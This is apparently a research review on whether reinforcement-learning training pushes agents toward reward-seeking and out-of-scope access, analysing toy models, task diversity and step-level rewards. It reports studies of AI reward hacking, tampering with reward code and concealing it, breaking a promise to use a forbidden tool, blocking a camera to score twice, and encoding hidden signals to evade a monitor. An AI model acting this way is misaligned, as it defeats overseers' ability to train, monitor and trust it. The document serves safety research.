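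The trained models also explored too little. In Boat Race they settled on the back-and-forth loop and never tried to complete a lap, so GRPO had no better rollout to compare with the loop. Çağatan and Zhao tried an algorithm that also compares individual actions taken from the same position. It made no difference on Absent Supervisor, because the models never tried the safe path. Prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. OpenAI's agents explored widely when the permitted route was blocked, while these models stayed with an easy reward close by. Outcome reward can apparently favor either behavior, depending on what the environment makes possible.

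In a third puzzle, Island Navigation, the agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode. The agent loses a point for every step. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal and lost fewer points by ending the episode early than by wandering around. A penalty on every step can make stopping the better option for an agent that doesn't know how to succeed, even though the power-seeking theorems suggest that most reward functions favor staying active.

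The puzzles test whether a model exploits a flawed reward, not whether it seeks access or computing power. The prompts didn't mention the purpose of the puzzle or any forbidden squares, so the models, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, weren't disregarding an instruction. Each training run used only one kind of puzzle, so the results don't show whether training on many other tasks would strengthen or weaken a tendency learned from one flawed task.

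## Whether more varied tasks concentrate or dilute the pressure

According to premise 3, variety among training tasks strengthens the moves that help with most of them. Variety could also weaken these moves, because a model that sees more kinds of tasks has more chances to learn when it doesn't need them. Which effect is larger depends partly on what the developer varies.

### Four kinds of variety

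Training tasks can differ in their goals, environments, graders or constraints, and a large number of tasks doesn't guarantee much variety in any of these. *AgentMercury* (2026), which describes a system for generating simulated business tasks, distinguishes the number of tasks from the diversity of the worlds they take place in. Its engineers generated 43,300 tasks but used only 3,200 of them in a reinforcement learning run. Because they drew these from a shuffled list, the sample still covered much of the structural variety in the full set. They also found that tasks with similar wording didn't reliably share a business domain, and that the tasks differed mainly in their tools.

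Each kind of variety makes some behavior less useful and may make other behavior more useful, as the date library illustrates.

| What varies | Example | Less useful | Possibly more useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Correct the weekdays, add a calendar, speed up a search | The fix for one fault | Anything that works throughout the shared container |
| Environments | Different files, tools and networks | A password that opens one server | Looking for passwords in general |
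| Graders | Hidden tests, a judge model, comparison with a reference program | A trick that fools one test program | Working out what the grader checks |
| Constraints | Some tasks allow a login, others forbid and penalize it | Logging in regardless | Checking what the task allows |

Varying only the goals can make access more useful. Suppose a developer writes a thousand different coding tasks, and all the containers can reach the same server, which has a weak administrator password. Correcting weekdays and speeding up a search have little in common, but the same login might help with both, for instance because the server stores old solutions. Logging in then fits the definition of a generic instrumental move because of a flaw in the sandbox, the isolated software environment that the tasks share. OpenAI's shared package server was a real case of this.

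If the developer gives each task a different sandbox, the password works in only one of them. But if most of the sandboxes have some flaw, looking for flaws still helps on most tasks. The added variety would then weaken one narrow exploit and strengthen a more general strategy. Looking for flaws stops being worthwhile only if most of the sandboxes are sound. The same reasoning applies to graders, since a model can't reuse one trick against many different graders but might learn to look for each one's weaknesses.

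### A toy model of concentration

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favor a single goal that applies in every context, because widely applicable patterns of thought are reinforced in more situations. The 2026 post *Physics of RL* turns this idea into a mathematical toy model. It builds on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which compares possible motivations by how well the resulting behavior scores in training.

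The toy model is about reward-seeking, which the post loosely defines as habitually reasoning about wanting reward and then acting on that reasoning. According to a footnote, much of the discussion could apply equally to other patterns that help on enough of the training tasks, such as instrumental power-seeking.

In each environment, the model either reasons about reward or doesn't, so

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L.

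Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, S is its expected reward when it does, and L is its expected reward when it doesn't. The post calls L the local skill because it comes from habits that work in one environment and may not help in others. The difference S − L is the skill gap. The value of p before training is the prior probability, which the post assumes is very small.

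The post converts p, S and L into scores that can take any value, as a language model does with the probabilities of its tokens. Let z be the score behind p. The simplest equation that fits the post's description is

rate of change of z in environment i = a × sum over environments j of [c(i, j) × p(j) × (1 − p(j)) × (S(j) − L(j))].

The pattern's learnability, a, is how fast it responds to training. Transfer, c(i, j), is the share of an update in environment j that also takes effect in environment i, and it equals 1 when i and j are the same. The two skills also improve with training and can transfer. S improves in proportion to how often the model reasons about reward, and L in proportion to how often it doesn't.

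When a model trains in a single environment, reward-seeking may start out more successful than the local skill, but the model rarely tries it, so nearly all the practice goes to the local skill. If the local skill catches up before p has grown much, reward-seeking loses its advantage and stays rare. Reward-seeking can prevail if its initial lead is large and the local skill improves slowly. It can also prevail without an initial lead if the model gets better at it fast enough.

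Adding environments changes the race when reward-seeking transfers better than the local skills do. Suppose there are N similar environments, and each passes on a share c of its update to every other. The total push on the pattern in any one environment is then

1 + (N − 1) × c.

With one environment, every pattern gets a push of 1. With 101 environments, a pattern with a share of c = 0.1 gets a push of 11, while one with c = 0.01 gets 2. More environments would increase the ratio between these pushes, but never beyond ten to one, the ratio of the two shares.

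This calculation assumes that each new environment brings its own training. If a developer instead divides a fixed number of rollouts among 101 environments, the push falls to about 0.11 for the widely shared pattern and 0.02 for the other. The model then learns both patterns more slowly in each environment than it would if trained on that environment alone, but the widely shared pattern slows less. *Physics of RL* assumes that training continues until nothing changes, so only the ratio of the two pushes matters there, but real training runs may stop long before that.

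### How much variety the toy model requires

The post defines critical diversity as the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking dominates after training. It finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments this takes, with the relationship roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

This follows from the equation for z. While p is small, each unit of push reduces 1/p by about the same amount. Suppose training in one environment would reduce 1/p by 10 before the local skill caught up. If p starts at 1 percent, 1/p falls from 100 to 90, so p rises only to about 1.1 percent. With c = 0.1 for reward-seeking and no transfer between local skills, bringing p to 50 percent takes about 100 environments. If p starts at 0.1 percent, 1/p starts at 1,000, and reaching 50 percent takes about 1,000 environments.

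The post's author also simulated up to 10,000 environments at a time, which differed in similarity, difficulty and starting skill. The result was qualitatively the same, provided that reward-seeking helped on average and transferred no worse than the local skills. The argument depends mostly on these conditions, which the simulations assume.

The author describes several assumptions as strong and unrealistic:

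- improving at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve performance when the model does think about it
- transfers from different environments simply add up
- every rollout either is or isn't reward-seeking
- a single number captures the tendency to seek reward

The author suspects that dropping the first assumption would favor reward-seeking. A model that thinks about its grader can still use what it has learned about Python, so improving the local skill would raise both S and L. A commenter on the post concluded instead that if reward-seeking mostly relies on local skills, the model may gain little from learning it, because improving those skills directly would take less effort.

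The toy model also assumes that both routes can eventually earn full reward, which is why the local skill can close the gap. A related simulation, Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, drops this assumption for a single task. Its model can solve only 80 percent of the problems honestly, so the honest route earns an average reward of 0.8, while hacking always earns 1. When hacking starts out rare, the model learns the honest route first but switches to hacking with enough further training.

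If the permitted route can't succeed on some tasks, a low starting probability may delay an out-of-scope move without preventing it. On those tasks, the out-of-scope move keeps its reward advantage however good the model becomes. A developer who repairs or removes these tasks could reduce the pressure without making the training less varied.

Access also differs from reward-seeking in how consistently it helps. The post treats reward-seeking as always favorable in training, if the model is smart enough to work out what earns reward and the extra reasoning isn't penalized. Logging in to another server helps only in some environments, so its average skill gap could be zero or negative, and adding more environments of the same kind would then discourage it. The argument for concentration is therefore stronger for information than for access.

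### How variety could weaken a move

A model that can read its task can skip a move when the task doesn't call for it, like the agent in the earlier example that went to the hub only when it needed to. Training can teach this only if some tasks reward skipping the move.

Transfer can make such exceptions harder to learn. Suppose 61 of 101 environments reward a login, and the other 40 penalize it equally strongly. With c = 0.1, the total push in a penalizing environment is −1 from its own penalty plus 0.1 × (61 − 39) from the other environments, which equals +1.2. At first, training therefore makes the login more likely even where it loses reward. With c = 0.01, the total is −0.78, so the model learns to avoid the login there.

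Later in training, once the model logs in on every attempt in the 61 environments that reward it, those environments stop reinforcing the login. The model can then learn the exception from the environments that penalize the login, as long as it still sometimes completes their tasks without logging in and can tell them apart from the others. Telling them apart is much easier when the prompt expressly forbids using the server than when the model has to infer the rule from whose name is on a password.

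Ordinary skills can also transfer well, which removes part of the advantage that *Physics of RL* attributes to reward-seeking. Local skills hardly transfer in one of the post's examples, but a commenter pointed out that arithmetic helps in many environments without being a form of reward-seeking. A model that gets better at reading error messages on one project will probably also repair other projects more easily, and so have less need for the maintainers' passwords.

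*RLVE* (2025) provides evidence that ordinary skills transfer. It trained four language models on nested sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 reasoning environments, then tested them on 50 environments that were in none of the sets. For all four models, larger training sets consistently led to better results. The experiment directly varied the number of environments, but it measured reasoning ability, not searching or access.

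*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a similar result from a less controlled comparison. It compares an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 20,000 artificial problems across four environments with one trained on 25,000 real programming-contest problems. The model trained on artificial problems did better on mathematics, which neither set covered, and was more likely to get at least one correct answer in ten tries on programming problems. But the artificial problems differed from the real ones in more than variety, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to having four environments.

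The curious-agent experiments suggest that transfer also varies from task to task, so a single value of c is only a rough summary for any move.

More varied tasks may also help a model discover actions it rarely takes. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) compared training on a diverse dataset with training on mathematics alone. The diverse data kept the model's entropy higher, meaning its outputs stayed more varied throughout training. A model that keeps trying different things has more chances to find a useful password, but also more chances to find a permitted solution that works. The researchers didn't examine what the extra variety in outputs consisted of.

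### Agents trained in very large task spaces

DeepMind trained agents on enormous numbers of tasks before developers did the same with language models. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which agents move objects around and compete or cooperate with other players. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent earned reward at each moment its goal was satisfied. The layout, goals and other players changed from task to task.

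One agent trained on about 700,000 games and then played Capture the Flag reasonably well, though it had never seen that game. Stooke and colleagues observed that the agent's behavior was often generally useful but not the best for a specific task. It experimented until it recognized that it had reached a rewarding state. It sought out other players to learn their state. If another player held an object related to the agent's goal, the agent tagged that player, whatever the player intended to do with the object. Tagging removed the player from the game for three seconds.

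This looks much like what premise 3 predicts. Looking at other players and taking objects out of their hands help with many different goals in that world. The tagging even resembles an acquisitive habit, since the agent tagged other players whether or not they were a threat. But agents couldn't see one another's goals, so tagging first may have been sensible. Stooke and colleagues describe these behaviors from observation and don't compare how often agents with narrower training behaved this way.

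*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a successor, AdA, whose environment has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. DeepMind's researchers added hidden rules, such as one that replaces two objects with a new one when they come close together. An agent could attempt the same task several times and remember what it had learned, so experimenting in an early attempt could help it earn reward in later ones. After training, AdA explored unfamiliar tasks to discover their rules, then used what it had found and refined its solution.

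The AdA paper varied the diversity of the training tasks, for instance by comparing training in many different layouts with training in one empty room. It reports that the size and complexity of the training task distribution affected how well agents adapted. It didn't test whether agents with broader training gathered more information than they needed. In the published examples, AdA used its early attempts to explore and its later ones to improve on a solution, as one would expect from an agent that has learned when information is useful.

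### How far reward hacking spreads

Most of the evidence on transfer in language models concerns reward hacking. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes a series of training environments with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the earliest, a model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In later ones, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then placed the model in an environment it had never trained in, where it could edit the reward calculation in a copy of its own code.

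The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of these it also tried to hide what it had done. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so chance can't explain the difference. Training the first model to stop flattering users reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it.

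Editing the reward calculation would help with almost any task, so it fairly closely resembles a generic instrumental move. The model did this only about 0.14 percent of the time, even though Anthropic had deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden space for planning. The experiment compared training on cheatable tasks with no such training, so it shows that misbehavior can transfer. Showing that variety increases the transfer would also require a model that got the same amount of reward for cheating in just one environment.

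*Countdown-Code* (2026) found broader transfer of ordinary cheating. Models that learned to cheat in one small testbed also cheated on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode, though less often on LeetCode. During training, cheating began at about the time the models' real performance stopped improving or began to fall. This timing is consistent with the skill gap in *Physics of RL*, because cheating gains an advantage when legitimate solutions can no longer increase the reward. Performance could also have stalled because the models had started to cheat.

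In a 2025 paper, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic also studied reward hacking in production training environments. OpenAI researchers cite this paper and two other studies as evidence that narrow misbehavior can lead to misbehavior in unrelated settings, including deception and sabotage of safety research. These results support a large value of c for some kinds of misconduct. They also suggest that broad transfer doesn't require broad training, since in some cases the model was trained on only one narrow form of misbehavior.

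### Growing attention to the grader

If variety concentrates the pressure on whatever the tasks have in common, reward-seeking is a natural place to look for the effect, because every reinforcement learning task has some kind of grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) measured reward-seeking in saved copies of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

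They began by making two copies of the model at the same stage. They fine-tuned one on artificial articles and papers which implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another party prefers ordinary loops. The other party might be the user or OpenAI's leadership. The articles for the second copy reversed the two preferences. Then

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions in the first copy) − (rate of comprehensions in the second copy).

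If the first copy used comprehensions in 70 percent of cases and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 40 points. A model that ignores both parties has a gap near zero, and one that sides with the other party has a negative gap. The second party's opposite preference matters because a model that believed everyone wanted comprehensions would also use more of them.

The average gap in the grader's favor tended to grow during training, while the gap stayed near zero when neither party was a grader. Later copies are therefore unlikely to have just become better at learning from the articles, since that should have increased the other gaps too.

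The researchers also tested a choice that involved access. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), an account of the same study, gives the results:

| Saved copy | Broke the promise when the articles said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
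|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late copy was more willing than the earlier one to use the forbidden tool when it expected a reward, and less willing when it didn't. A general habit of using any available access would have made it more willing in both cases.

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. One, based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for another, based on Kimi K2.5, which was consistent with Redwood's impression that this model had internalized hacking less strongly.

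The upward trend matches the toy model's prediction for a pattern that helps across many tasks, but the study didn't vary task diversity. The late copy just had more training. A run of the same length on a narrow set of tasks might have produced the same increase, or a larger one if the set had a particularly weak grader.

### Transfer of good behavior

The same mechanism should spread restraint, if training rewards it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had a language model generate realistic conversations that tested each trait in 12 domains. They replaced 5 percent of an ordinary reinforcement learning mix with these conversations and rewarded responses that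 showed the trait.

The new model scored higher than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The evaluations covered behaviors such as deception, reward hacking and giving harmful advice. The model also became less deceptive when using tools, although the added conversations didn't specifically train it to behave well during tool use.

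Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model whose 5 percent came entirely from health conversations. It improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On impossible coding tasks, where a higher score means less reward hacking, it scored 0.400, compared with 0.136 for the ordinary model. In another test, they kept the multi-domain conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. This produced no significant improvement on the ten evaluations they checked, while rewarding the traits improved scores on seven of them, so the improvements came from the reward rather than from exposure to the conversations.

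This is good evidence that varied training can also spread behavior that isn't acquisitive or deceptive. It also suggests that a small share of tasks can have wide effects if they reward something that transfers well. Developers might be able to counteract an unwanted tendency by rewarding restraint in relatively few settings, instead of penalizing every forbidden login in every environment. But the study didn't measure whether the models took access or compute they didn't need, and restraint in conversations may not transfer to a long task where the permitted approach has failed.

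The health-only model is also not a proper test of low diversity, because the other 95 percent of its training was OpenAI's standard mix. Its average improvement of 11.3 points and the multi-domain model's 9.1 come from different sets of evaluations, so they are not directly comparable.

### An experiment that varies diversity

*RLVE* and the AdA research varied the diversity of training tasks, but measured only how well the models performed or adapted. The studies of reward hacking, the grader gap and beneficial traits measured relevant behavior, but compared different rewards or stages of training. An experiment on premise 3 would have to vary task diversity and measure its effect on relevant behavior.

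Researchers could extend the earlier proposal for two matched sets of coding tasks, one in which logging in to another server sometimes helps and one in which it never does, by giving each of the four kinds of variety a low and a high setting. This would produce 16 mixes. One might have many goals in a single environment with one grader, while another has a few goals spread over many environments. Making both versions of each mix would give 32, and repeating each one three times would require 96 training runs. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) already worked at that scale, training reinforcement learning agents in more than 100 ways and testing them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Doing the same with language models would take much more compute.

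The repetitions are necessary because Geodesic's simulations sometimes reached very different outcomes from the same starting point, depending on which actions the model happened to try in its first few updates. All the runs would also need the same total number of rollouts, the same starting model and, as far as possible, the same share of tasks in which the login helps. Otherwise a mix with more environments might strengthen the model's tendency to use the login just by giving it more practice. For the mixes with varied constraints, researchers could add the penalty to tasks in which the login doesn't help, which would keep the share of tasks rewarding it the same.

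After training, the researchers would test each model in new environments where the task neither needs nor allows the login. If variety concentrates the pressure, models trained on mixes with more goals or environments should make more unnecessary logins than models trained on narrower mixes, even after subtracting the logins made by the matched models. If variety mainly teaches models when to skip an action, models trained on the more varied mixes should make fewer unnecessary logins, most clearly when some tasks in the mix forbid the login.

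*Physics of RL* suggests fine-tuning a model so that the pattern of interest starts out common enough to study, then checking whether less fine-tuning is needed as researchers add environments. If not, the toy model's central prediction is wrong for that pattern. A first test could use small open models and nested sets of environments like those in *RLVE*, and count the unnecessary logins alongside the usual scores.

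## Whether judging the steps changes what is rewarded

Changing the mix of tasks changes how often a move earns a reward. A developer can also change the reward itself by using process supervision, which scores individual steps for progress, correctness or approval. A progress score measures how much a step changed the chance of success. A correctness score measures whether the step is valid or matches what an expert did. An approval score measures whether an overseer, either a person or another model, judges that the agent should take the step.

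These scores can differ for the same step. Suppose the agent repairing the date library has found a maintainer's personal password in a log. Using the password to reach a server outside the task's scope raises the chance of passing the tests from 0.2 to 0.7.

| Score | What it measures | Score for the login |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Change in the chance of success | +0.5 |
| Correctness, by validity | Whether the command is well formed and works | Positive |
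| Correctness, by reference | Whether an expert did the same at this point | Zero, if the expert never used the password |
| Approval | Whether the overseer wants this step | −0.5, if its usefulness adds 0.5 and leaving scope subtracts 1 |

### From correct steps to useful steps

Early process supervision for language models dealt mostly with mathematics. Uesato and colleagues (2022) proposed scoring individual steps to encourage a good reasoning process. Lightman and colleagues (2023) had human raters label the steps, and trained a model to score correct steps above incorrect or irrelevant ones. Unlike an outcome reward, such a model can penalize a false deduction in a solution that reaches the right answer.

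Because human labels are expensive, later researchers estimated step scores automatically. They had a model complete the solution several times from a given point and counted how often it reached the right answer. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) report in *Rewarding Progress* that such scores had improved accuracy by only 1 to 2 percent over outcome scores. They also question whether steps should be scored for correctness, since a model may need to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer.

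Correctness is harder to define for an agent's actions than for a line of algebra. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) compares its method with several existing rewards for tool use. One rewards the agent for calling a valid tool with valid arguments and following a reference sequence. Another derives a reward for each step from such a sequence. NVIDIA's PivotRL similarly rewards a model for acting much as an expert did.

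A login with a stolen password can pass a validity check. Comparison with an expert's reference gives the login no credit, but only if the expert stayed within scope. The comparison may also give no credit to a permitted solution that the expert didn't think of.

### Scoring progress

With an outcome reward alone, the login gets +0.5 credit on average, but the credit varies from one rollout to the next. The chance of success before the login is 0.2, so the login gets +0.8 in a rollout that succeeds and −0.2 in one that fails. Since 70 percent of rollouts that log in succeed, the average is 0.7 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.2 = +0.5. A progress score gives the login +0.5 every time, even if the model later misreads the data file and fails. The average credit is the same, but training needs fewer rollouts to distinguish the login from the steps around it.

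Setlur and colleagues also argue, in general terms, that measuring progress by the success rate of the model being trained gives the same average update as outcome reward alone. They instead use a different model, the prover, to estimate the chance of success before and after each step, and add the change to the outcome reward. A very strong prover doesn't help because it succeeds from almost anywhere, and a very weak one doesn't help because it almost always fails. A good prover can be weaker than the model being trained.

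The tests used mathematics problems and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion weights. Compared with outcome reward, reinforcement learning with progress scores was five to six times as sample-efficient and improved accuracy by more than 6 percent. The resulting models also solved hard problems that the fine-tuned model hadn't solved even with a very large number of attempts.

On a coding task with a leaked password, the same efficiency would plausibly lead the model to the password route sooner. How much sooner depends on the prover. If the prover can repair the library without the server, the login doesn't change the prover's success rate and earns no bonus. If the prover needs the server as much as the model does, the login earns a bonus of +0.5 in addition to its credit from the outcome.

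### Step rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is an old technique in reinforcement learning called reward shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to do it without changing which policy is best in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

Klassen's lecture slides (2016) on their paper illustrate the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 for reaching its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal, going forward earns 2 points and going back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain points forever by going back and forth. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding toward a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

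Ng and colleagues' solution is to give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the additional reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

When γ, the weight on later rewards, is 1, the bicycle gains potential when it moves forward and loses the same amount when it moves back, so going in circles earns nothing extra. Their theorem is that a policy is best with these rewards if and only if it is best without them.

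Suppose the potential is the chance of success, and falls to 0 when the rollout ends. Logging in raises it from 0.2 to 0.7, which earns +0.5. If the tests then pass, the last step earns the outcome reward of 1 minus the potential of 0.7, or +0.3, for a total of 0.8. An agent that reads the code instead might earn +0.2 for that and +0.6 at the end, which also totals 0.8. A rollout that fails gets −0.2 by either route. The intermediate potentials cancel out, so every rollout receives its outcome reward minus the starting potential of 0.2.

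Klassen's slides give the general proof in terms of Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the same. The equation also holds for suboptimal policies, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal.

If using the password is the best policy under the outcome reward, it is therefore still the best policy after shaping. An effective scope penalty can't take this form, because it has to change which policy is best. If a developer gave the forbidden server a potential of −1, the agent would lose a point on entering and get it back on leaving or when the rollout ended.

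Other kinds of step reward can make access more attractive than the outcome reward does. Some earlier methods scored a step by the chance of success after it, rather than by how much the step changed that chance. If the agent's reward is the sum of these scores, ten steps that accomplish nothing after the login earn 7 points, compared with 1 for passing the tests. The agent would get the most reward by gaining access early and then putting off finishing the task. Setlur and colleagues point out that these scores can give undeserved bonuses to trivial steps, like restating the question.

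*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calls step reward models a direct application of potential-based shaping. That is true only if each step's score is a difference in potential and the credit for the step includes the later scores that cancel its own score. A reward of 1 for every valid step doesn't qualify, because the agent could earn more by taking more steps. Setlur and colleagues' method credits each step only with its own progress, so the guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged doesn't carry over when they use a separate prover. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* shows that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

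The theorem is also about the best policy, which a language model may never reach in training. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that for some algorithms that estimate the value of each action, shaping has the same effect as starting with different estimates. Shaping then works like a hint, which can matter a great deal if training is short. A model's chance of success also changes as it learns, but *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the theorem to potentials that change over time.

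### Approving steps without seeing their results

An approval score can change which policy is best, but under ordinary reinforcement learning a mild score of −0.3 for the login wouldn't outweigh the +0.5 the login receives on average from the outcome.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep later rewards from reaching earlier steps. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The two methods credit a step as follows:

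- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward at this step + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward at this step + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and it must not depend on what the step led to. With MONA, reading the log and using the password would each need approval. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, reading the log would also get credit because the password in it led to success. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a simplified causal model, that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards when it chooses an action, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does.

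The MONA paper compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same step scores for both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for passing the tests and for writing valid, correct ones, but not for writing tests that covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write very simple tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on held-out, high-quality tests.

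In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then made decisions from the rewritten text. In this artificial data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. The MONA model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it performed about as well as possible without that information.

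This is a small case of an outcome reward strengthening the use of forbidden information. But the monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the hiding. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still signaled it through tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality.

The third setting was a grid in which the agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in. The agent could obstruct the camera's view with a block, then put both blocks in the hole and score twice. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to do this, while the MONA agent, which optimized one step at a time, didn't.

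Another loan experiment tested whether MONA still works when approval depends on outcomes. The researchers replaced the overseer's judgment of each step with the result a frozen model got when it finished the task from that step. This score closely resembles a progress score from a separate prover. The model in training again signaled nationality, because the frozen model responded to its tone. The overseer's judgment and the frozen model's result both scored single steps, so the difference in behavior came from whether the score depended on actual results.

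MONA doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming setting, the model could still write code that just listed the expected answers. An agent also has an incentive to make its overseer approve of a bad action. The language models took only two steps per task, so the experiments don't show how well the method works over dozens of turns. In the grid, when approval was less accurate, the agent had to optimize over more steps to do the task well, although some settings still gave good performance without hacking.

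The method can also reduce performance because an overseer won't reward a step whose value it can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to expert players but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn such a move. They therefore didn't recommend the method for early 2025 models and proposed it for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

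### Step rewards for agents that use tools

Most recent methods for scoring agents' steps are meant to make the agents more successful, and many use information about results that MONA would exclude. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a judge model scores each action after seeing the state that followed it, and the system adds the average of the judge's scores to the outcome reward. *OpenClaw-RL* builds on RLAnything and reports that this earlier method did consistently better than outcome-only training on coding, text games and operating graphical interfaces. Seeing the next state helps the judge tell whether an action worked, but if it sees the server open after the login, it may count the login as progress.

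*AttnSR* (2026) estimates which steps were relevant to the final response without using a separate judge. It relies on the model's attention, which indicates how much the model drew on different parts of the earlier text. It rewards the steps it identifies as relevant if the rollout ended better than a running baseline and penalizes them if it ended worse. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, it improved performance at every checkpoint and reduced interactions with the environment by 29.9 percent.

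If this reduction came from dropping unnecessary actions, finer credit can weaken a habit of gathering information, access or compute. A command that prints the user's permissions would no longer get full credit just because it appeared in a successful rollout. But if the final response relied on a file that the agent got by logging in with the password, the login would get a larger share of the credit. Finer credit would therefore reinforce actions according to how useful they were, whether or not they were within scope.

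Scores from the environment have a similar limitation. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) trains agents to analyze satellite and aerial images, and bases its step rewards on structured feedback from the software they use. This avoids the cost and bias of a separate grader. But software can usually report only that a login worked, not whether the owner would have allowed it.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes DeepTravel, a travel agent whose training combines a judge model's score for each action with a score for the whole trip. A developer could write the judge's criteria to cover whether an action is permitted and within scope, as well as whether it is useful. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits suggests that restraint learned this way might spread to other tasks.

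### What step graders miss

Scoring every step takes a lot of work. At 64 turns per rollout, a batch of 1,024 rollouts contains about 65,000 steps. A person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,100 hours for a single update. Developers therefore use models as graders, which takes compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute of the monitored activity. This figure covers safety monitoring rather than step-by-step scoring, but it suggests that reviewing agents closely takes substantial compute even when models do the work.

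Model graders also make mistakes. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a test of step graders for tool use, finds that larger and generally more capable models do better. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) compares models' judgments of steps with human labels of how effective each step was. A grader could do well on this test and still approve the login, because the login was effective. An earlier test, AgentRewardBench, is closer to what an approval score needs because, as *AgentProcessBench* describes it, experts assessed side effects as well as success.

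Some violations are hard to see in any single step. An agent might read an error log, save part of a line to a file, and later open a connection using text from that file. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the whole sequence. OpenAI responded with a monitor that reviews the agent's steps as they accumulate and can pause the session.

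This complicates the choice of step size for MONA. Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the largest unit that an overseer can evaluate accurately. The overseer may not see what the agent is doing if the unit is too small, but a hack can fit inside a unit that is too large, and MONA gives no protection within a unit. Letting the overseer see all earlier steps would help, as long as the overseer doesn't see the outcome.

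Graders can also penalize permitted steps. The agent is allowed to use the test database password, but a grader that penalizes all password use would discourage it from doing so, much as Tang and colleagues' fixed penalty discouraged necessary searches.

A grader could judge an agent's purpose better by reading its reasoning, but penalizing visible reasoning can teach a model to hide it. Under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Such a grader can see that an agent opened a log, but not whether it was looking for an error message or a password. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning, as long as its verdict doesn't affect the reward.

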